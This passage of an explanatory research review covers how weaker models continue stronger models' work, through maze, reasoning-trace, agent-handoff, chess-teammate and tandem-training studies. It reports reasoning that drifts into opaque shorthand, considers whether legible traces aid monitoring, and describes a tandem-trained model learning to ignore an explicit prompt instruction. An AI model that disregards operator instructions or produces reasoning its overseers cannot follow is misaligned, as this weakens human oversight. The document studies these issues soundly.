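Handoff robustness can also be unfairly low. A model with a billion parameters would probably ruin a research-level proof however well the strong model had explained it. The low score would reflect the difference in ability more than the quality of the explanation. Comparing several strong models with the same partner on the same problems helps, because the partner's limits affect them all. Researchers could also give the partner an expert's explanation to see how much a good explanation can help it.

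The definition therefore overstates the partner's understanding when the partner works alone, has its errors repaired or copies the answer. When the task is too hard for the partner, the definition also makes the strong model's writing look less clear than it is.

West and colleagues argue that if the two models can construct a solution together, the weaker one must understand the stronger one well enough to continue. But Jiao and colleagues, whose later paper shares two authors with that one, concede that success under handoffs does not by itself show that the weaker model understands the reasoning. The weaker model might be using the stronger model's information, but success could also come from division of labour, error correction or partly independent reasoning.

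### Two agents and one maze

Most language models have had no training in working with a weaker partner. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of such models solve mazes through conversation. Each maze was a six-by-six grid whose best route took about seven to nine steps. Each model received a copy with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked.

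Splitting the map removes one of the problems with handoff robustness, because an agent cannot ignore its partner and solve the maze from its own copy. A separate model, GPT-4.1, read each conversation and extracted the moves the agents had agreed on. The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the best route and b is the distance left from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

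The researchers tested 32 models. Nearly all did worse at solving the mazes with a copy of themselves than alone, which is the gap in the paper's title. The drop was especially large for small models distilled from larger ones. Teams can therefore fail for reasons other than a difference in ability, so a low team score doesn't prove that a weaker partner couldn't follow a stronger one.

Many failures began with how the agents described the maze. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the mismatch was not immediately obvious.

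When the partners differed in ability, their score depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The 95% confidence intervals, ±0.04 and ±0.06, do not overlap. In Davidson and colleagues' example, o3's opening message set out a complete coordinate system, gave its starting position and asked for the missing information. GPT-4.1-mini's opening explained the symbols but not how to refer to positions. When o3 replied to an opening like this, it partly copied its partner's looser style and planned only the next few moves.

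This suggested a remedy, which the researchers call relay inference. A strong model starts the conversation with a weak one, and after two, four, six or eight turns, a second copy of the weak model replaces the strong one. Even a single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two copies of GPT-4.1-mini or two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote that message, so it could not have given away the route, and the message helped by making the conversation easier to continue.

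Weak models benefited more when o3 started the conversation than when it joined later to rescue them. The longer two weak models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

A maze is a narrow test of collaboration, and the experiment measures how well agents combine information, which is a different skill from continuing another agent's reasoning. The gap may also have changed, because developers have since released much stronger models than o3 and GPT-4.1-mini.

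### How much a partial solution helps

Roytburg and colleagues tested continuation more directly in March 2026. Twelve openly available reasoning models each answered 7,033 questions: 5,000 competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 1,585 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law-school admissions test. This produced 84,396 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer.

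For problems that all twelve models had solved, the researchers cut each trace after every third sentence. They gave the opening part to a weaker model, either Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) or Llama-3.2-1B. It could write up to 1,024 more tokens, and the researchers recorded whether it reached the right answer.

Their main measure is first-order transfer utility:

FOTU = (1/|X|) · Σ μ(x), summed over every x in X

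Here X is the set of cut-off points (2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of the trace), and |X| is the number of points. μ(x) is the weaker models' average accuracy after reading the first x% of a trace. With only four cut-off points and accuracies of 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, FOTU would be 55%.

A strong model that gave the answer in its first sentence might produce 90% at every point, and so a FOTU of 90%. A second measure, SOTU, is meant to expose this. It looks at where in the trace the weaker model first succeeds:

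SOTU = −Σ h(x) · ln h(x) / ln|X|

where h(x) is the share of traces for which the first success comes at point x, leaving out traces where the weaker model never succeeds. If the first successes are spread evenly over four points, SOTU is 1. If they all come at the first point, it is 0. If 70% come at the first point and 10% at each of the others, it is about 0.68. The two measures tend to pull in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.51 between them.

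FOTU doesn't subtract what the weaker model could do without seeing a trace, so a model's FOTU score partly reflects how easy the problems are. It is more useful for comparing strong models, because they all solved the same problems. The table shows each model's accuracy on all the questions, its rank for brevity (1 is the shortest) and its rank for FOTU (1 is the most helpful).

| Model | Accuracy | Brevity rank | FOTU rank |
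|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

According to the paper's abstract, the traces of the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. The table only partly supports the claim about performance. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks second from last for FOTU, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tie for third in accuracy, rank first and third. Magistral-Small ranks last, though its accuracy is in the middle.

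Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and FOTU, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to −0.36. That interval is too narrow to come from twelve models, so the calculation presumably treats many results from the same model as separate observations. The ranks in the table give a correlation of about −0.17, which becomes slightly positive without the two GPT-OSS models, both from OpenAI. The data are therefore weak evidence that more capable models in general are harder to follow.

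The link with trace length is much clearer. The six models with the shortest traces have the six lowest FOTU scores, and Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between length and transfer utility. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens per trace, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716. Longer traces may include steps that a strong model could skip but a weaker one needs.

Alternatively, a long trace might just contain the answer early, followed by a lot of rechecking. The researchers tested this by using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The new rankings correlated well with the old ones (0.84 on average). The rankings also changed little when a different weak model continued the traces.

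Roytburg and colleagues next asked whether traces that are easy to continue are also easy to check. They gave weak models complete traces, some of them wrong, and asked which were correct. Some of the wrong traces were a model's own mistakes on problems that most of the models failed. The rest were correct solutions that another model had altered by inserting an error and carrying it through to the end.

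On maths, a strong model's FOTU correlated with Phi-3-Mini's precision, the share of the traces it marked as wrong that really were wrong. For inserted errors, the correlation was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. For natural mistakes, it was 0.87, but only 0.48 after the same adjustment.

On the LSAT puzzles with inserted errors, higher FOTU was associated with fewer false alarms but not with the weak model finding more of the errors. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained after adjusting for length. The researchers suggest that a small model can recheck arithmetic from the trace, whereas checking a claim about chemistry requires facts it may not have. The model could still use the claim to reach the right answer, much as a weak model could use an unproved claim about quadratics.

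These correlations are based on at most twelve models, and Roytburg and colleagues warn against concluding from them that raising a model's transfer utility would make it easier to monitor. The study didn't test human readers. It also left out commercial models such as GPT-5, whose developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

Ordinary reward models would probably not encourage traces that are easier to continue. Among correct traces, scores from the two general-purpose reward models tested were almost unrelated to FOTU.

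### When a weaker agent finishes the job

More recent results on long computer tasks are encouraging. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied how to save money by having an expensive model start a task and a cheaper, usually weaker one finish it. The cheaper model receives the files as the first model left them and a record of what the first model did, and the first model never returns. Neither model had special training for this.

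The timing comes from a detector, a small model that reads the record after every turn and decides whether the work is ready to hand over. Its training data were 4,000 attempts at programming tasks, in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex had marked the earliest suitable moment. Codex looked for three conditions:

- The first model has produced a substantial piece of the solution, such as a program that runs.
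- Tests or inspection of that work have given some real feedback, though not necessarily a pass.
- Most of the remaining work is local, such as fixing a particular fault.

The researchers tested 11 pairs of models on two benchmarks. DeepSWE contains 113 long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work. The table gives some of the DeepSWE results as the percentage of tasks solved.

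| First model | Second model | First alone | Second alone | Together | Together, as a share of first alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B | 73.5 | 29.2 | 72.6 | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-27B | 61.1 | 29.2 | 58.4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | 67.3 | 29.2 | 61.9 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B | 68.1 | 29.2 | 60.2 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.3 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 113% |

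Kimi K3 handed over after an average of 35% of the turns it would have taken alone, and Qwen3.8-27B finished the work almost as successfully as Kimi K3 would have. Qwen3.8-27B solved only 29.2% of the tasks alone, so it can't have ignored Kimi K3's work and solved most of them independently. Kimi K3 also couldn't have repaired Qwen3.8-27B's mistakes, because it never regained control. Two of the objections to handoff robustness are therefore weak here.

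The first model may still be giving the answer away. The detector waits until that model has built a substantial part of the solution, so the second may inherit a nearly finished job. Li and colleagues don't report how many tasks would already have passed at the handoff.

In one of their examples, the task was to fit peaks in data from Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by how they scatter light. When GPT-5.6 Sol handed over after 30% of its solo run, it had not yet worked out what the horizontal axis meant, and Qwen3.8-27B fitted peaks in the wrong coordinates and failed. When it handed over at 45%, GPT-5.6 Sol had found and confirmed the conversion x = 10⁷/x_raw, and Qwen3.8-27B succeeded. As with the trick of writing the numbers in reverse, Qwen3.8-27B could use the formula even though it had not been able to find it.

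In ten of the 22 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the handoff lost at least 5% of the first model's accuracy. The other 12 lost less than that or improved on it. In the main results on Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 79.8% when finishing GLM-5.3's work and 82.2% when working alone.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Li and colleagues report GLM-5.3's solo score on DeepSWE at the same effort setting as 61.1% in their main results and 69.0% in another comparison. Given that variation, Kimi K3's loss of less than one point can't be distinguished from no loss, and some of the apparent gains may be due to chance.

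Handing work from the weak model to the strong one was less successful. In one test on DeepSWE, Kimi K3 took over after Qwen3.8-27B had run for 75% of its usual length. Kimi K3 solved 50.4% of the tasks when it could consult Qwen's history in a log file, and only 37.2% when the history was put directly into its context. Working alone, it solved 73.5%. As in the mazes, the strong model had trouble recovering from a weak model's poor start.

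AgentBaton shows that weaker models can often use strong models' work if the handoff comes at a good moment. When Li and colleagues handed over after a fixed number of turns instead, accuracy fell by 2.7 to 4.5 points in all four comparisons. The paper doesn't show that strong models' reasoning is easy to follow at any moment, and random handoffs would sometimes come before the first model had understood the problem.

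The weaker model also gets the stronger model's files and test results, which may matter more than the reasoning behind them. GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning isn't visible, yet Qwen3.8-27B could solve twice as many tasks when it continued from GPT-5.6 Sol's start as when it worked alone.

### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary text

When a partner receives only the reasoning, the style of that reasoning matters more, and RLVR can make it worse. In an AIME example from Jiao and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO repeatedly guesses the value of an intermediate quantity before finding that it cancels out. The final answer earns the same reward with or without the guesses.

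They also cite several reports by other groups. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 model trained by reinforcement learning, wrote reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. In 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. Another group extracted reasoning traces from commercial models in use that year and found obscure passages on difficult tasks.

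These reports show that the problem persists in the newest models, but strange-looking text isn't always hard to continue. A weaker model might handle a shorthand well once it had seen what the symbols meant. DeepSeek-R1, which is closely related to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, ranked third of twelve in Roytburg and colleagues' transfer test. Testing whether GPT-6 Astra's shorthand is a barrier would require stopping the model partway through a game and letting a weaker model play on.

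Forcing a model back to ordinary text could also make it less capable. Jiao and colleagues cite studies that trace part of the improvement from RLVR to a small number of tokens where the trained model departs furthest from the original. Suppressing all such departures might remove that improvement. Jiao and colleagues therefore include the weaker partner in the training, to try to preserve what the model has learned while keeping it usable by that partner.

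## Chess engines trained to play with a weaker teammate

Training strong models alongside weaker partners began in chess. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) asked whether the strongest available engine is also the best teammate for a weak player. The paper defines skill-compatibility as the ability to do well together with a less skilled partner, and it reports the first controlled test of the idea. Chess made this test possible because a strong engine can grade every move, and because other engines already imitated human players of a given skill level.

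### The strong engine and the weak one

The strong engine was Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its Elo rating was about 3050, higher than that of the best human players. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, or about 64% for a 100-point rating advantage.

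The weak engine was Maia 1100. CSSLab, a research group at the University of Toronto, created Maia by adapting Leela's design and training it to predict human moves rather than find the best ones. The group built nine versions, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, and trained each on 12 million online games. Maia 1100 imitates players at about the 20th percentile. In positions from real games at that level, it picks the move the person made more than half the time.

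Maia's errors follow human patterns too. When a person blunders badly, for example by leaving the queen undefended, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. A teammate could therefore learn which mistakes to expect from Maia, which would be impossible if it played well except for random blunders.

### Two games for mixed teams

Hamade and colleagues paired a strong engine (the senior) with Maia (the junior) and had them play against another such pair in two variants of chess.

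In one variant, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate plays it. The senior can influence its junior only through the positions it leaves on the board, and it cannot predict whether it will be the one to continue its own plan. West and colleagues later applied these random handoffs to language models.

The other variant, hand and brain, is popular with grandmasters and amateurs. The senior is the "brain" and names a type of piece, such as a knight. Maia is the "hand" and picks a move with that type of piece at random, weighted by the probability it gives each move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often skips the best move in favor of one that suits his partner.

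A team's score is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games, so two equal teams would each score 50%. Each result is based on 1,000 to 10,000 games.

### Three ways to build a compatible senior

The researchers built three kinds of senior, called Tree, Expector and Attuned.

Tree is Maia with search added. Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations of a game, concentrating on moves to which a neural network assigns a high probability or that have turned out well so far. Leela guides this search with a network trained to win. Tree uses only Maia's network, both to propose moves and to estimate who is winning, so it explores the kind of game that 1100-rated players might produce. It therefore models both juniors realistically but seriously underestimates the opposing senior, which it also models as an 1100-rated player.

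Expector has a model of every other player in the game. In the coin-flip variant, it considers each possible move m and works through the next two turns, the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. Either member of each team might play, which makes four equally likely cases:

best move = the m that maximises ¼ · Σ E[w | m, s], summed over s = 00, 01, 10, 11

The first digit of s shows which opponent replies and the second shows which teammate moves next, with 0 for a senior and 1 for a junior. E[w | m, s] is the team's expected probability of winning after those two turns, according to a strong engine. Suppose Expector is choosing between a sharp attacking move and a quiet one, with these made-up probabilities of winning:

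| Who replies, then who moves next | Sharp move | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing senior, own senior | 62% | 58% |
| Opposing senior, own junior | 40% | 56% |
| Opposing junior, own senior | 70% | 66% |
| Opposing junior, own junior | 48% | 64% |
| Average | 55% | 61% |

Expector chooses the quiet move because its junior would probably mishandle the attack that follows the sharp one. An engine that assumed strong play from everyone would use only the first row and choose the sharp move.

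In hand and brain, Expector looks one move ahead. For each type of piece p, it takes the probability D_p(m) that Maia would choose move m with that piece, and picks

best piece = the p that maximises Σ D_p(m) · w(m), summed over the moves m

Suppose the best move on the board is a knight move that would give the team a 70% chance of winning. If Expector names the knight, Maia will find that move only 30% of the time and will otherwise play a knight move with a 45% chance of winning, so the team's overall chance is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45, or 52.5%. If Expector names the rook, Maia will play a move with a 58% chance of winning 90% of the time and one with a 50% chance otherwise. That gives the team an overall chance of 57.2%, so Expector names the rook.

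Expector needs no training, but it is slow because every move requires calls to several engines. The researchers treat it as a gold standard for a senior that knows its partner.

Attuned is Leela fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on the results of 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia, with a separate version for each variant. It doesn't simulate its partner when choosing a move. Hamade and colleagues consider it the most practical of the three, and it is the closest to the later work on language models.

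### Weaker engines, better teammates

Each new senior played with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and Maia 1100. It also played ordinary chess one-on-one against Leela. The last row of the table gives the results when the senior was another copy of Maia.

| Senior | Coin-flip score, with Maia | Same senior alone against Leela | Hand-and-brain score, with Maia | Same senior alone against Leela |
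|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% | 56.5% | not applicable |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% | 55.0% | 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The hand-and-brain version of Expector names only a piece, so it can't play alone. The standard errors are at most 1.5 percentage points, and at most 0.5 for the team scores of the three new seniors.

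All three seniors were better teammates than Leela in both variants, but all lost heavily to it when playing alone. Expector scored 66.5% with a teammate, equivalent to an advantage of about 120 Elo points, but only 14% alone, a deficit of about 315. The contrast is starker for Tree, which scored 0.5% alone, a deficit of roughly 900 points.

The solo games rule out the simplest explanation, that the new seniors are just better at chess. Another possibility is that Leela is a poor teammate because it is so much stronger than Maia, in which case any weaker senior would do better. Hamade and colleagues tested this by using Maia itself as the senior, the weakest and most similar partner Maia could have. That team scored 7.5% in the coin-flip variant and 27.5% in hand and brain, so being similar to one's partner is clearly not enough. An ordinary engine about as strong as Attuned would be a closer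 comparison, since Maia is such a weak senior that its team might lose for that reason alone.

In hand and brain, Tree scored higher than Expector, although Tree is far weaker alone. This suggests that an accurate model of the partner isn't the only thing that matters either. Tree perhaps did better because it searches further ahead than Expector, which looks only one move ahead.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

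A senior can gain from weak players without helping its teammate, because the other team has a junior too. Both juniors were copies of Maia 1100, so a senior that can predict its partner's mistakes can also predict the opposing junior's.

To study this, the researchers measured each move's loss, which is how many percentage points it takes off the team's probability of winning. A perfect move has a loss of zero. The table gives the average loss per move in the coin-flip games.

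| New senior | Its own loss | Leela's loss | Loss of its junior | Loss of Leela's junior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1.91 | 1.15 | 3.57 | 4.46 |
| Expector | 1.37 | 1.16 | 3.37 | 4.21 |
| Attuned | 1.43 | 1.17 | 3.77 | 4.19 |

Every new senior played worse than Leela, but its junior outplayed Leela's junior by a larger margin. Tree lost 0.76 more points per move than Leela, while its junior lost 0.89 fewer than Leela's junior, for a net gain of 0.13. Attuned had a net gain of 0.16. Expector lost the least compared with Leela and had the largest net gain, 0.63, which fits its higher score. The gap between the juniors was widest in positions where a team was already close to winning, where a weak player's mistakes can lose the most points.

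These averages don't show whether a senior made its own junior play better or made the other junior play worse. The researchers therefore distinguished three effects:

- Tricking makes the opposing junior lose more on its next move.
- Helping makes the senior's own junior lose less on its next move, after the opponents have replied.
- Indirect effects arise later, for example when an early choice leads to a different kind of game.

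Comparing the two teams' juniors directly would be misleading because the teams faced different positions. Hamade and colleagues used two methods to correct for this, and the figures below come from one of them. In each pair, the first number is for the new senior and the second is for Leela in the same games.

| Effect on the juniors' losses | Tree / Leela | Expector / Leela | Attuned / Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
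| Tricking | 0.54 / −0.03 | 1.38 / −0.27 | 0.25 / −0.01 |
| Helping, when the opposing junior replies | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.61 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.34 |
| Helping, when the opposing senior replies | 0.46 / 0.15 | 1.88 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| Indirect effect | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

All three seniors tricked the opposing junior. Tree and Expector also helped their own juniors, and Expector did so most when Leela replied. The researchers believe that when the opposing junior replied, Expector's moves tricked that junior instead. Expector showed no beneficial indirect effect, which is unsurprising because it plans only two turns ahead.

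Attuned, the only senior that learned by training with its partner, showed no short-run helping. Its junior's next move was about as good as that of Leela's junior in one case and slightly worse in the other. Its advantage came from tricking and from indirect effects, and the researchers' further analysis suggests that the indirect effects mattered more. The indirect effects might include real cooperation, such as steering the game towards positions that Maia plays well. But they might equally come from steering towards positions that the opposing Maia plays badly, and a single figure for the indirect effect can't separate the two.

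Attuned's results show that training in a mixed team can improve the team's performance, but they are weak evidence that such training makes a senior more helpful to its partner. Expector provides better evidence of cooperation. A version that aimed only to help its own junior scored 57.0%, enough to beat Leela's team, though a version that aimed only to trick the opposing junior did better, at 62.5%.

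This matters for applying the method elsewhere, because two models solving a maths problem together have no opponent to trick. Any gain there would have to come from the collaboration or from better solo work. West and colleagues describe the chess work as a proof of concept and list the move away from a competitive game as one of their additions to it.

### What the brain does for the hand

The senior's effect on its partner is easier to isolate in hand and brain. The researchers compared the loss from each move with the loss from the move Maia would have made if it could choose any piece. Expector's choices of piece reduced the loss by an average of 0.30 points per move. Attuned's increased it by 0.07 and Tree's by 0.22, so the brain with the highest score made its own hand play slightly worse.

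Tree's advantage came from the positions its team reached. On its own, Maia would have lost 3.29 points per move in the positions Tree's team faced, compared with 3.75 in those Leela's team faced. Even with the losses added by Tree's interference, its team lost less per move than Leela's, 3.55 points compared with 3.76.

Part of the effect was again on the opponents. Sometimes the brain chose a different piece from the one Maia would have moved, and Maia then picked the move the brain would have played. After Tree made such a correction, the opponents' next move lost an average of 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 after a correction by Leela.

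Both Tree and Attuned agreed with Maia's own choice more often than Leela did. A good brain can't simply defer to Maia every time, though, because Maia scored only 40% against the team of Leela and Maia when it chose every move without a brain. Making the hand move a different piece sometimes led to a worse move, which lost one or two points, but successful corrections saved between four and six.

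### Changing the partner

In all these results, the seniors were built for and tested with the same partner, Maia 1100. A teammate would rarely have such an exact model of a person, so Hamade and colleagues also tested the seniors with partners they were not built for.

The researchers first varied the junior's skill, using Maia 1900, the strongest version. Compatibility partly carried over between the two skill levels. They then replaced the generic junior with models of 23 individual players. The median score was 53.3%, and 18 of the 23 results were statistically significant wins. This small advantage shows that a senior can adapt to a type of player and still give some help to individual players it has never played with.

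The seniors' advantage did not carry over to a junior of a different design. This junior was a version of Stockfish, another leading engine, and had been weakened to the same strength as Maia.

CSSLab's earlier tests suggest why. The group weakened Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it could look, and found that it chose the same move as a person only 35–40% of the time. Even the weakest version matched the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated ones. CSSLab compares the weakened engine's play to ordinary Stockfish with a lot of noise added. A senior built around Maia anticipates the errors of a weak human player, but a weakened Stockfish makes different ones.

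Compatibility therefore depends on the partner's style as well as its skill. Two partners with the same rating can need different kinds of help, and an engine trained with one may not work well with the other. This is a problem for any plan to train a strong model with a small one and then pair it with a human, because the small model could succeed as often as the person but fail in quite different situations.

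### Knowing the team and knowing the game

Later experiments with Leela and Maia also found that skill is a poor substitute for knowing one's teammates. In *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), Maia 1900 and a version of Leela with similar strength each proposed a move, and a "manager" chose between them when they differed. The team played against a version of Stockfish that looked only one move ahead.

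Maia alone scored 40.0% against this opponent and Leela alone 35.2%. Choosing between their proposals at random gave a score in between, so mixing the two players did not help by itself. With a much stronger Stockfish as manager, the team peaked at 50.1%, although that Stockfish would have scored 94.2% playing its own moves. A manager trained only on the results of the team's games reached 54.4%, even though it did not see the proposed moves and had no prior knowledge of chess.

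Much of the expert's shortfall comes from having only two moves to choose from, but the trained manager's team had the same restriction and still scored higher. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a very strong manager judges each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and so misjudges what its weaker teammates will do next. This would also explain Leela's poor results as a senior.

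The trained manager lost its advantage over the expert when the teammates differed more in ability. With a somewhat stronger Leela as Maia's teammate, the trained manager still improved on Leela alone, but by less than the expert did. With even stronger versions of Leela, neither manager improved on Leela alone. However, a manager can ignore a weak teammate, whereas a senior in Hamade and colleagues' games has to let Maia play.

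### Models of players instead of people

No people played in Hamade and colleagues' experiments, so the results show compatibility with models of weak players, not the players themselves. For *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), Nargund, Caetano and colleagues had 21 people play hand and brain with Maia, but they studied when people chose to switch roles and used an ordinary Maia as the teammate.

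The models available to stand in for human players have improved since. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced the nine separate Maia models with a single one that covers all skill levels. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts that model to individual players from a small number of their games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) reports that Maia-3 matches 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia models match 51.6%. The same network design also added more than 100 Elo points to the strong engine, Leela.

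A more accurate model of the partner should help a senior like Expector, whose choices depend directly on it. But even Maia-3 mispredicts more than four moves in ten, and some of those errors are unavoidable because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* points out, the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

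## Tandem training of language models

West and colleagues adapted the random handoffs of coin-flip chess to language models in October 2025 and presented the work in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. In their version, the weak model takes over a partly written solution instead of a board position, and the text reflects whatever writing habits the strong model has picked up.

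### Two models, one solution

The strong model being trained (the senior) and the frozen weaker one (the junior) receive the same question, though each can have its own prompt, for instance in a different language. They then write a single answer together:

1. Both models read the question and the answer so far, and each proposes the next token.
2. If the active model's token would begin a new word, a fair coin decides which model is active from that point. Otherwise the same model stays active and finishes its word.
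3. The program adds the active model's token to the shared answer and discards the other one.
4. When the answer is complete, the program compares its final number with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
5. Training updates the senior according to this reward. The junior never changes.

In the main experiments, the models wrote two rollouts for each question. The second reversed the coin flips of the first, so each model wrote where the other had written in the first. This made the two rollouts more varied. The update was a simple variant of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. It raised the probability of every token in the correct rollouts and ignored the incorrect ones.

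The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In one, Julie spends $8 on green lettuce and $6 on red lettuce, both at $2 per pound, and the task is to find how many pounds she bought. GSM8K's solutions use an odd notation that repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets after the equals sign and then gives the result, as in "8 + 6 = «8+6=14»14". Only the senior has learned this notation.

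Suppose two rollouts have both reached "8 + 6 =". The table shows an invented continuation, word by word.

| Next word | First rollout: writer | First rollout: word | Second rollout: writer | Second rollout: word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | senior | «8+6=14»14 | junior | 14 |
| 2 | junior | + | senior | / |
| 3 | junior | 14 | senior | 2 |
| 4 | senior | = | junior | = |
| 5 | senior | «14+14=28»28 | junior | 7 |

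In the first rollout, 14 appears twice, and the junior treats the two numbers as separate amounts and adds them. The senior's last step is correct arithmetic, but the answer is 28 and the reward is 0. In the second rollout, the junior writes a plain 14, the senior divides by the price, and the answer of 7 earns a reward of 1. Training makes the second rollout more probable, so after "8 + 6 =" a plain 14 becomes more likely and the bracketed version less likely.

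A single pair of rollouts gives a noisy signal. If the junior had divided correctly in the first rollout, the notation would have earned the full reward. The reward also applies equally to every word of a rollout, whether or not that word helped, which West and colleagues acknowledge is coarse. Handoffs discourage the notation only if using it lowers the average success rate over many rollouts.

### Why the turns are random

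When a coin flip decides which model writes each word, a model keeps control for two words on average, and control switches about 50 times in a 100-word solution. The senior cannot predict which words the junior will write, so it has to keep the solution usable for the junior at almost every point. If the junior instead took over after every twentieth word, the senior could write text the junior could not follow for most of its turn, then end with a plain sentence. West and colleagues chose random turns partly to prevent this.

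These short turns also let the senior correct the junior's mistakes, and training rewards those corrections as well as text the junior can follow.

Unlike system prompts, examples of clear solutions and rewards for clarity, tandem training doesn't depend on someone's definition of clear writing. The developer doesn't even need to know how the two models differ. In the lettuce example, nothing mentions angle brackets, but they become less common if they make the pair fail.

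West and colleagues compare tandem training to dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training so that the network learns not to depend too much on any particular pattern of activity among them. Tandem training randomly has a less reliable model generate text in place of the senior, so the senior learns not to depend on particular ways of reasoning or writing. Both methods make these random changes only during training, and the trained model then works alone.

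Unlike dropout's random noise, the junior has its own language, style and typical mistakes. Training with it should therefore favour solutions that suit this particular junior, which are not always simpler or clearer for anyone else. Similarly, the chess engines' advantage with Maia did not carry over to a weakened Stockfish.

### Dropping a notation the junior doesn't know

In the first experiment, the two models differed in skill. The senior was a version of Llama-2-7b, an open 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. It solved 39% of the 1,319 test problems and used the angle brackets in 99% of its answers. The junior was the ordinary chat version of the same model, prompted with instructions and two worked examples. It solved 24% and did not use the angle brackets.

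The researchers trained the senior for one pass through the training problems, or roughly 100 updates. They saved a copy after every ten updates and tested it on its own. Within 20 updates, the share of answers with angle brackets had fallen from 99% to 0%. The senior's accuracy was then 33%, lower than before but still well above the junior's.

Reinforcement learning can change a model's style for many reasons, so West and colleagues ran a control. They trained the same senior with the same algorithm, but let it write every rollout alone. The notation stayed at 99% in every saved copy, so the training algorithm and the maths problems were not enough on their own to remove it. The junior's involvement caused the change, though the control cannot show which part of that involvement was responsible.

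### Adopting the junior's language

In a second set of experiments, the junior also worked in another language. Its prompt was in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, while the senior, again the GSM8K specialist, read the questions in English. The researchers measured the senior's language with a language classifier. Because the classifier was not built for text that mixes languages, as tandem rollouts often do, they ran it over overlapping eight-token stretches of each answer and averaged the results.

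The notation again disappeared within 20 updates. The senior switched completely from English to the junior's language within 50 updates with three of the four juniors, but took up to 80 with the Bulgarian junior. The senior's accuracy stayed significantly above the junior's throughout, but the juniors were very weak here. The base model's accuracy ranged from 24% in English to 12% in Serbian.

The third set of experiments used the chat model for both roles, so that neither model had special maths training, and the prompts were in two different languages. The senior usually adopted the junior's language within about 20 updates. When neither language was English, the senior switched to English at around the tenth update before adopting the junior's language.

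West and colleagues looked at the rollouts to find out why. Early rollouts often began in a mixture of the two languages, which seemed to confuse the models, then switched partway through to English, the main language of Llama 2's training data. Rollouts that ended in English were more often correct, so the senior learned to write English. But the frozen junior kept starting in its own language, and the senior eventually switched to that language too.

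This result shows that pressure from a partner can override an explicit instruction. The prompt for each language other than English included an instruction to answer only in that language and a warning that answers in any other language were invalid. A senior with a German prompt and a French junior therefore learned to ignore the instruction to answer only in German. The researchers intended this, because they had chosen language as something for the senior to adapt. In a deployed system, the developer might want the senior to keep following an instruction even if a weak partner handles it badly.

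Changing language raised the accuracy of seniors that began below their juniors until they caught up, and tended to lower the accuracy of seniors that began above their juniors, though never below the junior's.

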